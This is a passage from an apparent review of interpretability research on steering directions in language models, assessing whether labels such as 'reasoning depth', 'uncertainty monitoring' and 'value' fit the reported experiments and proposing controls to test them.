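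Sheng and colleagues then added λ times the average of the four differences at every layer and token. On maths tests, negative λ shortened the traces and positive λ lengthened them, while the length of the final answer hardly changed. Accuracy generally fell as traces got shorter. Moderate positive steering raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024 from 50.4% to 55.0%, or 11 more correct answers in 240 attempts.

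Results outside maths were less consistent. The table shows the number of reasoning tokens and the accuracy for three cases.

| Model and task | λ = −0.2 | λ = 0 | λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32B, predicting the output of code | 231 tokens, 52.1% | 1,202 tokens, 79.5% | 3,466 tokens, 86.0% |
| 1.5B, predicting the output of code | 1,972 tokens, 26.3% | 4,682 tokens, 8.7% | 10,482 tokens, 0.8% |
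| 14B, graduate-level science | 886 tokens, 15.4% | 6,366 tokens, 50.8% | 5,137 tokens, 50.2% |

The first row fits a direction for useful reasoning. In the second, the extra text made the answers worse. Sheng and colleagues found that this model tended to stop following its instructions in overlong responses, some of which hit the length limit. In the third, both positive and negative steering shortened the traces, so the direction did not even control length. The science questions have four options, so guessing would give about 25% accuracy. The 15.4% accuracy therefore suggests that strong negative steering stopped the model from giving usable answers, which is different from making it reason less.

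The researchers also looked at how the direction changes the length of the reasoning. Positive steering lowered the logit of the marker that ends the reasoning, and negative steering raised it. This effect was much larger than the effect on randomly chosen tokens. Positive steering also raised the logits of words such as "Wait", which the researchers take as a sign that the effect is "not superficial". However, the reported change for "Wait" is about 0.0000001, far too small to affect how often the model writes it.

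Sheng and colleagues also multiplied the end marker's logit by a constant, without steering. With a factor of 0.8, the 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote 16,159 reasoning tokens instead of 4,317, and its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 82.8% to 0.15%. They conclude that the change in the logit results from planning rather than causing it. But this is a very blunt intervention. If the logit is 20, a factor of 0.8 lowers it by 4 and cuts the odds of stopping about 55-fold at every token. Subtracting a small constant, chosen to match the effect of steering, would be a fairer comparison.

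The paper supports a name such as "predicts and changes trace length in maths", but its results on code and science show that the name should not be broader. It doesn't compare the direction with random vectors of the same norm.

### Long traces against very short ones

Sun, Yan and Weng (2025), in *ThinkEdit*, built a direction from the reasoning itself. They had DeepSeek-R1-Distill models answer 1,000 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, then subtracted the average activation over reasoning traces of under 100 tokens from the average over traces of more than 1,000 tokens. The two groups differ in more than length, because a trace of under 100 tokens has little room for checking or second attempts and has no late token positions.

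Adding the direction lengthened the reasoning traces of all three models tested. On 200 GSM8K problems, adding it raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy by about 10% but lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's by about 10%. Longer reasoning did not reliably help on 140 of the hardest MATH problems, which should have benefited most if the direction represented reasoning depth. Subtracting the direction reduced accuracy on both sets.

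The researchers then edited the models' weights. They found the 2% of attention heads that pushed activations most strongly towards short reasoning, and removed the part of those heads' output along the direction. The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the full GSM8K test rose from 82.3% to 89.0%, although its traces across all the tests were only 3.6% longer on average. The smallest model improved from 79.2% to 83.3% with traces 6.7% shorter. Accuracy on the hardest MATH problems changed by less than one percentage point in both models.

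The total amount of text hardly changed, so longer output cannot explain the gains on GSM8K. The edit mainly lengthened the shortest traces, so the models may have stopped skipping steps on problems they could already solve. Better instruction-following may also have contributed. Sun, Yan and Weng noticed that the original model sometimes ignored the multiple-choice format, and the smallest model's score on elementary maths questions rose from 68.5% to 86.2% after the edit. The label "very short reasoning" for the negative end of the direction fits these results better than "reasoning depth" for the positive end.

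### Directions that end the reasoning

A direction can shorten or lengthen a reasoning trace just by changing when the model stops. Jayabahu and Adeleke (2026), in *The Halt Vector*, built such a direction for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. In problems the model solved correctly, they looked for the point after which its probability for the first token of the right answer stayed at 0.9 or higher. They then subtracted the average activation before this point from the average after it.

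At layer 18, steering strength and trace length correlated at −0.82. Moderate positive steering shortened traces by 31% but lowered accuracy from 72% to about 56%. At layer 6, the correlation was −0.60, and negative steering prevented the model from finishing. A control vector of the same norm, built from a guessing game, had almost no effect on trace length at that layer (+0.09). The effect is therefore specific to the direction, but it justifies only a modest label. As Jayabahu and Adeleke point out, the direction separates late positions in a trace from early ones, so it is unsurprising that steering along it pushes the model towards what it does at the end of a trace.

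In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026) built a similar direction for Llama 3.1 8B. They told the model to begin its steps with "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on, and to put a marker before its final answer. They subtracted the activation just before each step from the activation just before the answer marker, and averaged the differences. Adding the resulting direction shortened the model's reasoning, and subtracting it lengthened it.

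Trace length changed smoothly up to a steering strength of about 0.8, and accuracy changed by only about one percentage point at strengths up to 0.4. Beyond 0.8, the model repeated steps without making progress. Fewer than 1% of traces looped at strengths up to 0.5, so the added length in that range was mostly new text. Between 0.5 and 0.8, some of the added length could already be repetition, even though length still changed smoothly.

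The team also tested whether activations show how many steps the model has completed. Probes trained on the numbered solutions identified steps in free-form solutions with best-layer accuracies of 83% to 93%. But each probe only distinguished one step from all the others. The solutions typically have about five steps, so if these are plain accuracies, a probe that always output "not step 3" would be right over 80% of the time. AUROC would be a better measure. Accuracy on numbered solutions is much higher, close to 100% for the first steps, but in those solutions the model has already written the earlier step numbers.

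### Three ways to lengthen a trace

Suppose three directions each increase a model's average trace from 4,000 to 6,000 tokens. The first delays the end marker, the second makes the model repeat itself, and the third makes it carry out steps it would otherwise have skipped. Only the third should be called "reasoning depth". Trace length doesn't distinguish it from the other two, but other measurements do.

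| Test | Delays the end | Causes repetition | Adds useful steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop rate | Little change | Rises | Little change |
| Distinct steps | Any new ones mostly re-check a finished answer | No change | More of them before the answer |
| Problems that need more steps | No special benefit | No special benefit | Largest gains |
| Accuracy at equal token budgets | No better than suppressing the end marker | Worse | Better |

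**Loop rate** is the share of traces that get stuck repeating earlier text. It takes little compute to measure, and researchers should report it at every steering strength. Loop rate does not detect repetition of the same argument in new words, so researchers also need to count **distinct steps** by splitting each trace into steps and merging those that do the same calculation.

Even distinct steps can be unnecessary. Sheng and colleagues show a model computing 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … − 100. It gets −50 by pairing the terms, then again by adding the odd and even numbers separately, and again from a formula, using 2,253 tokens in total. After negative steering, it pairs the terms once and stops. The original trace has more distinct steps, but the extra ones come after the model has found the answer.

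Jayabahu and Adeleke find where the useful part of a trace ends by cutting the trace off at different points and making the model answer immediately. They call the earliest point at which it answers correctly the forced-answer point, and everything after it is potential slack. A useful direction should add steps before this point on problems that need them, while one that only delays the end adds text after it. Researchers should require correct answers at several successive points, because a single correct answer could be a lucky guess.

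The extra text can also reduce accuracy. In the same model, Jayabahu and Adeleke found that reasoning beyond the best stopping point turned a correct answer into a wrong one on 21.0% of problems and corrected a wrong one on only 5.1%. Sun, Dong and colleagues found that making a Llama model write "Wait, let me double check" before every final answer cut its accuracy on GSM8K by 30.5 percentage points. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) instead made words such as "wait" and "hmm" less likely in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which shortened responses on MATH-500 by about 1,000 tokens each with little change in accuracy at any difficulty level.

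**Gains on problems that need more steps** are harder to explain by a general effect on the model's answers. Sun, Dong and colleagues came closest to testing for such gains, though they used a different kind of steering. They computed the average path of activations through correct solutions and steered the model's activations back whenever they moved too far from this path. Accuracy rose from 75.4% to 83.0% on problems the model had answered in six steps and from 67.7% to 75.4% on those with seven, but did not improve on problems with two to five. The percentages imply 13 more correct answers out of 171 and 5 more out of 65. With eight steps, the model got one fewer right out of 31. The pattern is promising, but the steps were counted in the model's own answers, and a problem may require more or fewer. An independent count, for example from reference solutions, would better measure how many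 steps each problem needs.

Matching difficulty matters when building the direction as well as when testing it. One way to do this is to sample many correct solutions to the same problem and compare the long ones with the short ones. This doesn't work for Sheng and colleagues' direction, because the activation at the opening marker is the same for every solution to a given question. They would instead need pairs of questions matched in topic, wording and difficulty but with different typical trace lengths.

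A comparison at equal token budgets shows whether the direction does more than make the model reason for longer. Suppose steering raises accuracy from 60% to 66% and the average length from 4,000 to 6,000 tokens. The researcher can suppress the end marker in the unsteered model until its traces also average 6,000 tokens. If its accuracy also reaches 66%, steering has no advantage over delaying the end marker. Both versions should have the same length limit and have to answer when they reach it. Otherwise, a longer trace may score worse only because the model ran out of tokens. The edited models in *ThinkEdit* come close to meeting this standard on GSM8K, since their accuracy rose with little change in length.

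### Effort matched to difficulty

A model that wrote 10,000 tokens for every question would produce long traces without adjusting its effort. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) objects to treating length as "thinking effort" because it finds only a weak link between the length of a trace and the computation a problem requires. Models do write more on harder MATH problems, but people rated the difficulty of those problems, and their ratings may not match the computation needed to solve them.

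Jayabahu and Adeleke tested the match problem by problem. They trained the model on only 24 problems to imitate the activations that steering would produce after the forced-answer point. On five unseen benchmarks, the trained model wrote about 24% fewer reasoning tokens, and its accuracy was roughly unchanged. The cuts were larger on problems with more slack (correlation 0.70). On the training problems, the same procedure cut reasoning by 25% with the halt vector and by 4% with the guessing-game direction, but increased it by 10% with a random direction.

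This is good evidence that a model can learn to stop when further reasoning is unnecessary. But the information about when to stop came from the forced-answer points, and the direction only supplied a way to stop. The projection onto this direction also kept rising well after the model could answer correctly, so a monitor could not use it to tell when the model had reasoned enough. "Halting" is therefore an accurate label for the direction, while "appropriate effort" would better describe the trained model.

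### Reasoning as opposed to recall

Some researchers use "reasoning" to mean working something out instead of remembering it. In *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) looked for a direction that separates the two. They had GPT-4o score questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions, from 0 for pure memory to 1 for pure reasoning. They split these questions at 0.5, then added maths word problems to the reasoning group and factual and humanities questions to the memory group. To get the direction, they subtracted the memory group's mean activation from the reasoning group's at the last token of the question, before the model had answered. Projections onto this direction had a rank correlation with GPT-4o's scores of 0.84 in Llama 3 8B and 0.75 in Mistral 7B.

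The direction separated the two groups across all these datasets and in several languages, which makes a purely lexical explanation less likely. But the researchers had used the same datasets to build the direction, and the reasoning questions contain more numbers and calculations. A direction for "this question involves quantities" might separate the groups nearly as well. Testing the direction on logic puzzles without numbers, and on questions that only ask for a memorised number, such as the year of a treaty, would help distinguish between the two labels.

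Hong and colleagues then steered four base models, adding the direction on reasoning questions and subtracting it on memory questions. They chose the steering strength using validation data. The largest gains were for Gemma 2 9B on MMLU-Pro, where accuracy rose from 29.2% to 44.7% on reasoning questions and from 37.5% to 50.1% on memory questions. On the other four datasets, Gemma 2 9B gained between 0 and 1.6 percentage points. Because the gains were so uneven, part of the effect could be specific to MMLU-Pro. For example, steering could help the model answer in the expected format.

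A further test used 184 questions that Llama 3 8B had answered wrongly and whose projections disagreed with GPT-4o's scores. Steering towards the side indicated by GPT-4o's scores raised accuracy from 0% to 21%. Accuracy could not fall, because the original answers were all wrong. MMLU-Pro questions usually have ten options, so even a random second guess would be right about a tenth of the time. Steering with random vectors would show how much of the 21% was due to the direction.

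The most relevant experiment uses GSM-Symbolic, which changes the numbers and other details in 100 GSM8K problems to make 5,000 new ones. A model that has memorized the original problems should do worse on the new versions. When Hong and colleagues subtracted the direction, accuracy fell more on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K, as expected if the models could answer the original problems from memory. Subtracting a small amount of the direction slightly raised GSM8K accuracy.

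This difference is better evidence for "reasoning as opposed to recall" than the separation of question types, but the altered problems may also be harder for other reasons. Comparing original problems with their own variants, using sets on which the unsteered model is equally accurate, would help rule this out. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that they studied fairly small models giving short answers. The experiments do not show that the direction makes a reasoning model think for longer or in more steps.

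### Work in the late layers

"Depth" can also refer to the layers of the network. In *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) measure it by applying the logit lens at every layer and comparing the predicted next-token probabilities with those of the last layer. They use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they differ. A prediction settles at the first layer where the divergence is at most 0.5. The deep-thinking ratio is then

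deep-thinking ratio = tokens that settle in the last 15% of layers / all tokens

In a model with 36 layers, a token counts if its prediction settles at layer 31 or later. If 30 of the 200 tokens in a trace count, the ratio is 0.15.

The researchers sampled 25 answers to each question in four maths and science tests, using eight versions of reasoning models. They sorted the answers into five groups by ratio and correlated each group's average ratio with its accuracy. The mean correlation was 0.69, compared with −0.59 for the number of tokens. But each correlation uses only five points, and one was −0.66. Simple confidence measures had mean correlations of up to 0.61, so the ratio's advantage over them is modest.

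The ratio may partly measure when the model converts a result into words. The logit lens can only read information in the form used by the output layer, and Billa's experiment with Gemma showed that a model can hold the right token many layers before the lens can detect it. A prediction may therefore settle late even if the model did no more work.

*The Tell-Tale Norm* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses a different signal, the length (norm) of the activation vector. For each layer, the researchers trained an SAE and picked five features that were more active during step-by-step answers than during direct ones. Both these features and the norm rose sharply in the last quarter of the layers, with rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.88 across layers. These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because longer activations tend to produce larger feature strengths whatever the features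 represent, and two quantities that both grow across layers will correlate. The features may also respond to the wording of step-by-step answers, as Ma and colleagues found for many "reasoning features". The norm was also higher during step-by-step answers within the same layer, which is a fairer comparison.

The researchers tested whether the model needs its high-norm activations by shrinking them to a tenth of their length. Accuracy fell much more than when they shrank the same number of randomly chosen activations. But this removes more from longer vectors, for example 180 units from a vector of length 200 and only 90 from one of length 100. The control should match the size of the change as well as the number of activations.

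Three methods based on the norm improved results by an average of 4.5% in relative terms. One of them chooses the answer with the largest norm summed over all its tokens, so it favours longer answers as well as larger activations. Zhang, Ding and colleagues do not regard the norm as a complete measure of reasoning. The norm also has no direction, so it cannot show that any particular vector represents "depth".

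The deep-thinking ratio could help test such a vector. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the answer "13" settled in late layers when it first appeared but in earlier layers when the model repeated it. Steering that only causes repetition should therefore lengthen the trace and lower the ratio. If the ratio stays the same or rises as the trace gets longer, and accuracy improves on problems that need more steps, "reasoning depth" becomes a more plausible label.

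## Uncertainty monitoring

The term "uncertainty monitoring" comes from research on metacognition, which *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* defines as the capacity "to monitor and evaluate one's own knowledge and performance". Labelling a direction "uncertainty monitoring" is a stronger claim than labelling it "uncertainty", because it means that something inside the model estimates how uncertain the model is and that this estimate influences a further decision, such as whether to answer a question, look up the answer or pass the question on.

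Uncertainty monitoring is easy to confuse with three simpler things: the spread of the model's answer distribution, the model's probability of being right, and the doubt it expresses. Suppose a model has to pick the capital of Australia from four options and can look up the answer first.

| How the model divides its probability | Spread | Probability of being right | Expressed doubt | Looks it up |
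|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% on Canberra | Low | 97% | None | No |
| 97% on Sydney | Low | 1% | None | No |
| 25% on each option | High | 25% | "I think" | No |
| 25% on each option, told to sound sure | High | 25% | None | Yes |

The label "uncertainty monitoring" is justified only if an internal estimate of the model's uncertainty produces the behaviour, such as a decision to look up an answer. A model that divides its probability evenly between answers and then guesses is uncertain, but its uncertainty has no further effect. A fair die is just as unpredictable without monitoring anything. A model that looks up the answer may be monitoring its uncertainty, even if it sounds sure, but it might also look up every question about Australia regardless of how uncertain it is.

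### Spread and the probability of being right

Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, measure spread with the entropy H of the model's probabilities for the M answer options:

consistency = 1 − H / log M

Consistency is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if the model is certain to pick one of them. If a model asked for the capital of Australia puts 97% on one option and 1% on each of the other three, its consistency is 0.88, whether it favours Canberra, the correct answer, or Sydney. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the Sydney example in *The Confidence Manifold* to argue that output uncertainty cannot expose such errors, because models state misconceptions as fluently as facts.

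A probe trained to predict whether a model will answer correctly can instead predict how consistently it answers when the topic changes. Yax and colleagues trained ten open models, each with a linear probe, to predict their own accuracy on a question before answering it. On new topics, the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.73, compared with 0.04 for the confidence that the untrained models stated. But in many cases the models had mostly learned to predict how consistently they would give the same answer. For Qwen3.5-9B on medical questions, the predictions correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy, and they were far too high on questions where the model reliably chose the same wrong answer. The predictions matched accuracy better than consistency only in arithmetic (0.99 against 0.84), where the test topics were close to the training topics.

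Spread is harder to measure when a model reasons at length, because a single word can change its final answer. Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken*, generated many alternative continuations from each token of a reasoning trace and recorded how often each final answer occurred. They then trained linear probes to predict these frequencies from the activations of Llama 3.2 3B. On ten algebra questions, the average loss at the best layer was 0.11, the same as predicting 72% and 28% for two equally likely answers. Probes predicting the same frequencies from Gemma 2 2B's activations on the same text had a loss of 0.19, equivalent to predicting 78% and 22%.

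The comparison suggests that Llama's activations contain information about its possible answers beyond what another model can get from the text. The evidence is modest, because Gemma is smaller and may simply represent the text less well. The researchers also tested the probes on other tokens from the same traces, and neighbouring tokens usually have similar answer frequencies.

Zur and colleagues also steered Llama towards particular answers. In one example, steering often worked before the model wrote the word "loss", which settled the answer, but hardly worked afterwards. Researchers who steer along an uncertainty direction should therefore do so before the answer is settled. However, the study concerns the spread of possible answers and doesn't involve a decision in which the model could use information about that spread.

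### Expressed doubt

Models express doubt in hedging words or, when asked, as a number. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes research in which leading models largely failed to express their underlying uncertainty faithfully, even with specialised prompts. GPT-4o chose the examples for Venhoff and colleagues' "uncertainty estimation" vector based on what the models wrote, so the vector represents expressed doubt.

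*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) builds a direction from activations with high and low stated confidence. Steering along it moved the average confidence that Llama-3.1-8B stated on maths problems from 18.2 to 85.8. The researchers asked the model only for its confidence, not for a solution, so the result supports no label broader than "stated confidence".

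Asking for a rating can also disturb the state a researcher wants to measure. In Martorell and Bianchi's experiments on states such as wellbeing and focus, a rating question shifted the projection by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and so did a question about the length of the previous answer. They did not study confidence, but recording the projection before asking the model how sure it is makes sense as a precaution here too.

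### Delegation as a behavioural test

Researchers can test for uncertainty monitoring without access to activations. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) adapts tests designed for animals, which cannot report their confidence in words. In the Delegate Game, a model can answer each question itself or hand it to a teammate whose earlier results it has seen, and the aim is to maximise the team's correct answers. A model that monitors its uncertainty should delegate mainly the questions it gets wrong in a separate test taken alone.

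A model could also delegate questions that would look hard to anyone, so Ackerman calculated partial correlations, which measure the association left after removing whatever the control variables can predict. The controls included topic, question length and, for one set of questions, human difficulty ratings. For some models, they also included the model's guess of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

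Across 17 models and four question sets, the partial correlation between getting a question wrong and delegating it to a teammate was at most 0.3. The correlation between delegating and the entropy of the model's answer probabilities reached nearly 0.5 in the best model, accounting for about a quarter of the remaining variation. Entropy is the fairer measure of monitoring, because a model cannot respond to an error it has no internal sign of. Some models also hardly ever delegated, even when the teammate had a perfect record, so a low correlation may reflect reluctance to delegate rather than the lack of an internal estimate of uncertainty. Newer models generally did better.

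These results show that some models' decisions follow their uncertainty, but not which activations are responsible. They are a useful first check because if a model's delegation is unrelated to its uncertainty, no direction in that model can be correctly labelled "uncertainty monitoring" for that decision.

A change in the delegation rate is much weaker evidence, because a single sentence can produce it. In *Nudgeability*, Saxena and Upadhyay (2026) inserted "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer" at the end of a model's reasoning and let the model continue. In nine open models, the median delegation rate was 20.6 percentage points higher after the sentence expressing doubt. Only 42% of the changed decisions suited the model's abilities, meaning that the model delegated a problem it had failed alone or answered one it had solved. With random changes, that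 share would have been 2 percentage points lower.

A model that followed the sentence every time would also score no better than chance, because it would change every decision it could. The swing was 20.6 points, though, which left plenty of room for selective changes. This matters for steering experiments because a direction that only adds doubtful phrases to the model's reasoning would probably raise delegation too, without carrying any information about the model's knowledge.

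### Evidence for an internal estimate

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, provide some of the best evidence for monitoring. They first recorded how much probability GPT-4o gave to its chosen answer on 1,000 factual questions, then asked the same questions with an option to abstain. The earlier confidence predicted abstention about ten times as strongly as the question's difficulty, its wording or the availability of relevant outside information. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%.

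The researchers then told the model to abstain whenever its confidence was below a given threshold, which they varied from 0% to 100%. The threshold and the model's earlier confidence had effects of similar size on whether it abstained, as one would expect if the model compares its confidence with the threshold. But it did not apply the rule exactly. When its confidence was 80%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of only about 46%.

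To test whether confidence controls abstention, Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma 3 27B along the difference in mean activations between 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence answers, all of them correct. Steering from low to high confidence reduced abstention from 66.5% to 7.0%, while accuracy on the questions the model answered fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. The additional answers were therefore right about half the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Steering seems to have changed the model's tendency to answer without destroying its knowledge.

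The label "confidence" is less well supported, because the researchers defined confidence as the probability of the best answer minus the probability of abstaining. The average probability of abstaining was 0.27 in the low-confidence group and 0.12 in the high-confidence group, so the direction may partly represent how ready the model is to abstain. The paper attributes 67% of the steering effect to a shift in confidence, but that measure also includes the probability of abstaining, which largely determines whether the model abstains. The analysis therefore can't separate the model's estimate of its chance of being right from its decision to abstain. Building the direction from questions without an option to abstain would test the label better.

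It is also unclear what the model is estimating. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had Gemma 4 31B answer questions and later decide whether to show each answer to a user or withdraw it. Activations recorded just after the answer, before any mention of withdrawing it, predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94 but the answer's correctness with an AUROC of 0.66. Kumaran concludes that the model represents its readiness to commit to an answer in a direction nearly perpendicular to the direction for correctness (cosine −0.01).

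The difference in AUROC is better evidence for this than the cosine. Each probe had thousands of weights and only 2,000 examples, so errors in the weights could have pushed the cosine towards zero even if the true directions overlapped.

Across eight models, stated confidence also predicted the later decision better than it predicted correctness, by an average of 0.16 AUROC. For the four models that answered without reasoning first, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that was predictable from the answer probabilities. The remainder still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). Steering Gemma 4 along the part of the stated-confidence direction perpendicular to the answer-probability direction also changed how often it withdrew its answers. These results fit the label "readiness to commit" better than "probability of being right".

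### The Llama-3.3-70B study

*Reusable Uncertainty Representations Support Metacognitive Behavior in Llama-3.3-70B*, presented at ICML in 2026, avoids building the decision into the direction. The researchers fitted directions to the uncertainty in the model's answer logits on factual multiple-choice questions. They then tested the same directions on other datasets, on the model's stated confidence and on its decisions to delegate.

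The directions transferred to all three new settings, where they also promoted output related to abstaining, and steering along them shifted delegation. Transfer from one kind of measurement to another is good evidence that the directions don't just represent hedging words or the "delegate" option, because multiple-choice answers would be unlikely to produce such a direction. Question difficulty is a more serious alternative explanation, because hard questions tend to spread the answer probabilities and also give the model a reason to delegate. A direction representing how hard a question looks could therefore transfer in the same way.

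Ablation had weaker and more selective effects than steering. The researchers conclude that the directions are sufficient to influence delegation but not uniquely necessary for it. *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty* (2025) reports several distinct linear representations of uncertainty, and removing one would leave the others in place. The delegation study therefore gives better support for the claims that the directions track uncertainty and can control delegation than for the claim that the unaltered model relies on them. An accurate name would be "an uncertainty direction that can influence delegation".

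### The value axis: one direction, several possible names

*The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) describes a direction in Qwen3-8B that resembles uncertainty with the sign reversed. The paper calls it "value", the reinforcement learning term for expected future reward. On this reading, the projection onto this direction shows how likely the model's current approach is to succeed.

Jiang and colleagues built the direction from 300 conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and receives +1 or −1 after each attempt. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the player's turns in the style of Qwen. The player eventually discovers the rule and then satisfies it on the first attempt in every later paragraph. Using the first of these later paragraphs, they computed the direction as the average activation after the rule-satisfying token minus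 the average before it. On 25 rules not used to build it, the direction separated tokens before the rule-satisfying token from tokens after it with an AUROC above 0.95.

The name "value" doesn't fit this contrast particularly well. The player has already received a +1 and stated the correct rule before the paragraph begins, so its expected reward should be high from the first word. The player meets the rule's requirement at the dash, and the tokens after the dash also come later in the paragraph. A direction that tracked either of these differences would also produce the high AUROC.

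Tests on other tasks give the name more support. Jiang and colleagues had the model solve 455 competition maths problems and then asked it, "Do you think your answer is correct?" The projection was higher when the model replied "yes" than when it replied "no". When they asked whether the answer was incorrect, the pattern reversed, so the direction does not simply represent the word "yes". Projections were also lower in traces that contained phrases such as "Wait", and fell just before the model backtracked. Steering towards low value increased backtracking, while steering towards high value reduced it and made the model write code with fewer comments.

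Other results fit "value" less well. The projection fell when the researchers shuffled the lines of working code (d = 1.05), which usually breaks it. But it also fell when they only shortened the variable names (d = 0.69), and this change was easier to detect than real bugs. Renaming variables consistently doesn't stop a program from working, so the direction may partly track how normal the code looks. Among prompts from real users, requests to extract facts in a fixed format were at the top of the scale, while a request for a one-paragraph synopsis of the ballet *Swan Lake* was near the bottom, although the model could presumably write one.

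The logit lens results are also ambiguous. The two tokens that the direction promotes most are the Chinese for "other problems" and "omission", though Jiang and colleagues point to encouraging words among the top 30, such as the Chinese for "bonus points".

Several names make the same predictions in most of these tests. Choosing between them requires cases in which they disagree.

| Rival name | A case that would separate it from "value" | Result |
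|---|---|---|
| The word "yes" | Ask whether the answer is incorrect. | The effect reverses, which rules out this name. |
| Liking or positive tone | Train the model to prefer a word, then measure the projection when the user writes it. | Almost no change, which counts against this name. |
| Confidence in being correct | Reward the model for wrong answers to easy questions. | Not reported |
| Task progress | Compare early and late tokens in attempts that are going to fail. | Not reported |
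| Normal-looking text | Use working code with unusual names. | The projection falls, which counts in favour of this name. |

The test for liking is the most careful of these. Jiang and colleagues trained models to choose a particular word from a list, such as "accordion", and measured how often that word had the highest projection on the value axis. In ten of these models, training raised this share from 24.1% to 35.9% of trials when the word appeared in the model's reply, but only from 19.3% to 20.2% when it appeared in the user's message. With another direction, built by comparing whole paragraphs before and after the first +1, the increase appeared in both places. The researchers interpret that direction as representing general goodness and the value axis as representing the model's confidence in its own course of action.

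A researcher could separate "value" from "confidence in being correct" with a game in which only false answers earn points. A model that is given the rule and answers that the capital of France is Lyon should assign a high probability to earning points and a very low probability to its answer being true. A high projection onto the direction would then support the label "value", while a low one would support "confidence in being correct".

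The paper reports no comparison with random directions and no control for token position. The researchers could easily control for position by splitting unsuccessful paragraphs at the same points and checking whether the later tokens still score higher. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) uses a related control, steering at neighbouring tokens as well as at those expected to carry confidence information. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their direction may contain components specific to the guessing game. Until someone runs the missing controls, "on track in its own reply" describes the evidence better than "value" or "uncertainty monitoring".

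### Tests for "uncertainty monitoring"

A researcher should first convert projections into probabilities that the answers are right, for example with a logistic regression fitted on separate questions, and check that about 80% of the answers assigned a probability of 80% are right. AUROC cannot test this, because it depends only on the order of the scores. The researcher should then repeat the check on questions where the model gives the same wrong answer every time. If the assigned probability is still 80%, the direction tracks how consistent the model's answers are, and the label should describe the spread of answers instead of the probability of being right.

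Difficulty and wording have to stay the same while the model's uncertainty changes. Multiple-choice questions are convenient for this, because Kumaran and colleagues observed that the order of the options affected GPT-4o's accuracy and confidence. A researcher could find one order of a question's options in which the model is sure and another in which it is not, then compare the projections onto the direction before the model answers. Both versions have the same topic, difficulty and words, so a direction that responds only to hard-looking questions would show no difference.

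The direction should also work for a decision that wasn't used to build it. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* gives an encouraging example of transfer through training. After Llama-3.1-8B was trained only to decide when to answer and when to delegate, its stated confidence also matched its answer uncertainty better.

Reversing the delegation rule would make the transfer test stricter. The researcher could tell the model to delegate only the questions it is sure about, so that a trainee can practise on easy ones. If the direction represents uncertainty, steering towards uncertainty should then reduce delegation, whereas a direction that merely promotes the "delegate" option would increase it under either rule.

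If a direction supports uncertainty monitoring, ablating it should weaken the link between uncertainty and delegation, which Ackerman's partial correlation measures. The overall delegation rate matters less. A model that still delegates 30% of questions after ablation, but regardless of its uncertainty, has lost its ability to monitor that uncertainty. If it delegates fewer questions but they are still the ones it is most uncertain about, the ablation has only reduced its tendency to delegate.

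Finally, steering should change whether the model delegates without changing how well it can answer. The researcher can check this by removing the option to delegate and comparing the steered and unsteered answers. In the Llama-3.1-8B study, interventions changed the model's confidence reports but largely preserved its accuracy.

Steering can make the model more uncertain without changing its accuracy. For example, it could lower the probability of the top answer from 90% to 40% and still leave that answer in first place. Delegating would then be a correct response to the model's new state. A test of whether the direction carries the model's estimate therefore has to show that steering changes delegation while the answer probabilities stay the same.

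## Exploration versus certainty

The label "exploration versus certainty" describes a direction along which the model tries out options at one end and is sure of its answer at the other. The label treats exploration, a behaviour, as the opposite of certainty, a state, but a model can explore while confident or commit to an answer while unsure.

Suppose a model can press one of two buttons. Button A always pays 50. Button B pays either 80 on every press or nothing on every press, with equal probability. If the model has one press left, it should choose A, because B pays only 40 on average. If it has ten presses, it should try B first. It will earn 800 if B pays, and 450 if B pays nothing and the model goes back to A. The average is 625, compared with 500 for pressing A ten times. B's payout is equally uncertain in both games, but exploring makes sense only in the longer one.

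Real models also commit to an answer while unsure. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) observe in *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* that reasoning models sometimes stop, saying they have spent long enough and will go with their current answer. A model explores while confident when it solves a problem a second way to check an answer it already expects to be right.

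A contrast set for this label would normally compare hesitant, searching texts with confident, settled ones. The two groups differ in both behaviour and state, so the resulting direction could represent either.

Some researchers define exploration and certainty as opposites. In *Token Hidden Reward* (2025), a training step encourages exploration if it raises the likelihood of correct responses less, and exploitation if it raises that likelihood more. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) uses the entropy of next-token predictions as a signal of exploration, and finds higher entropy on words such as "first", "recall" and "thus" in a Qwen model's maths solutions. But entropy may be high at "thus" only because "so" and "therefore" would work equally well. If a researcher defines exploration as low confidence, a correlation between the two is not evidence that the label is right.

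### Four behaviours called exploration

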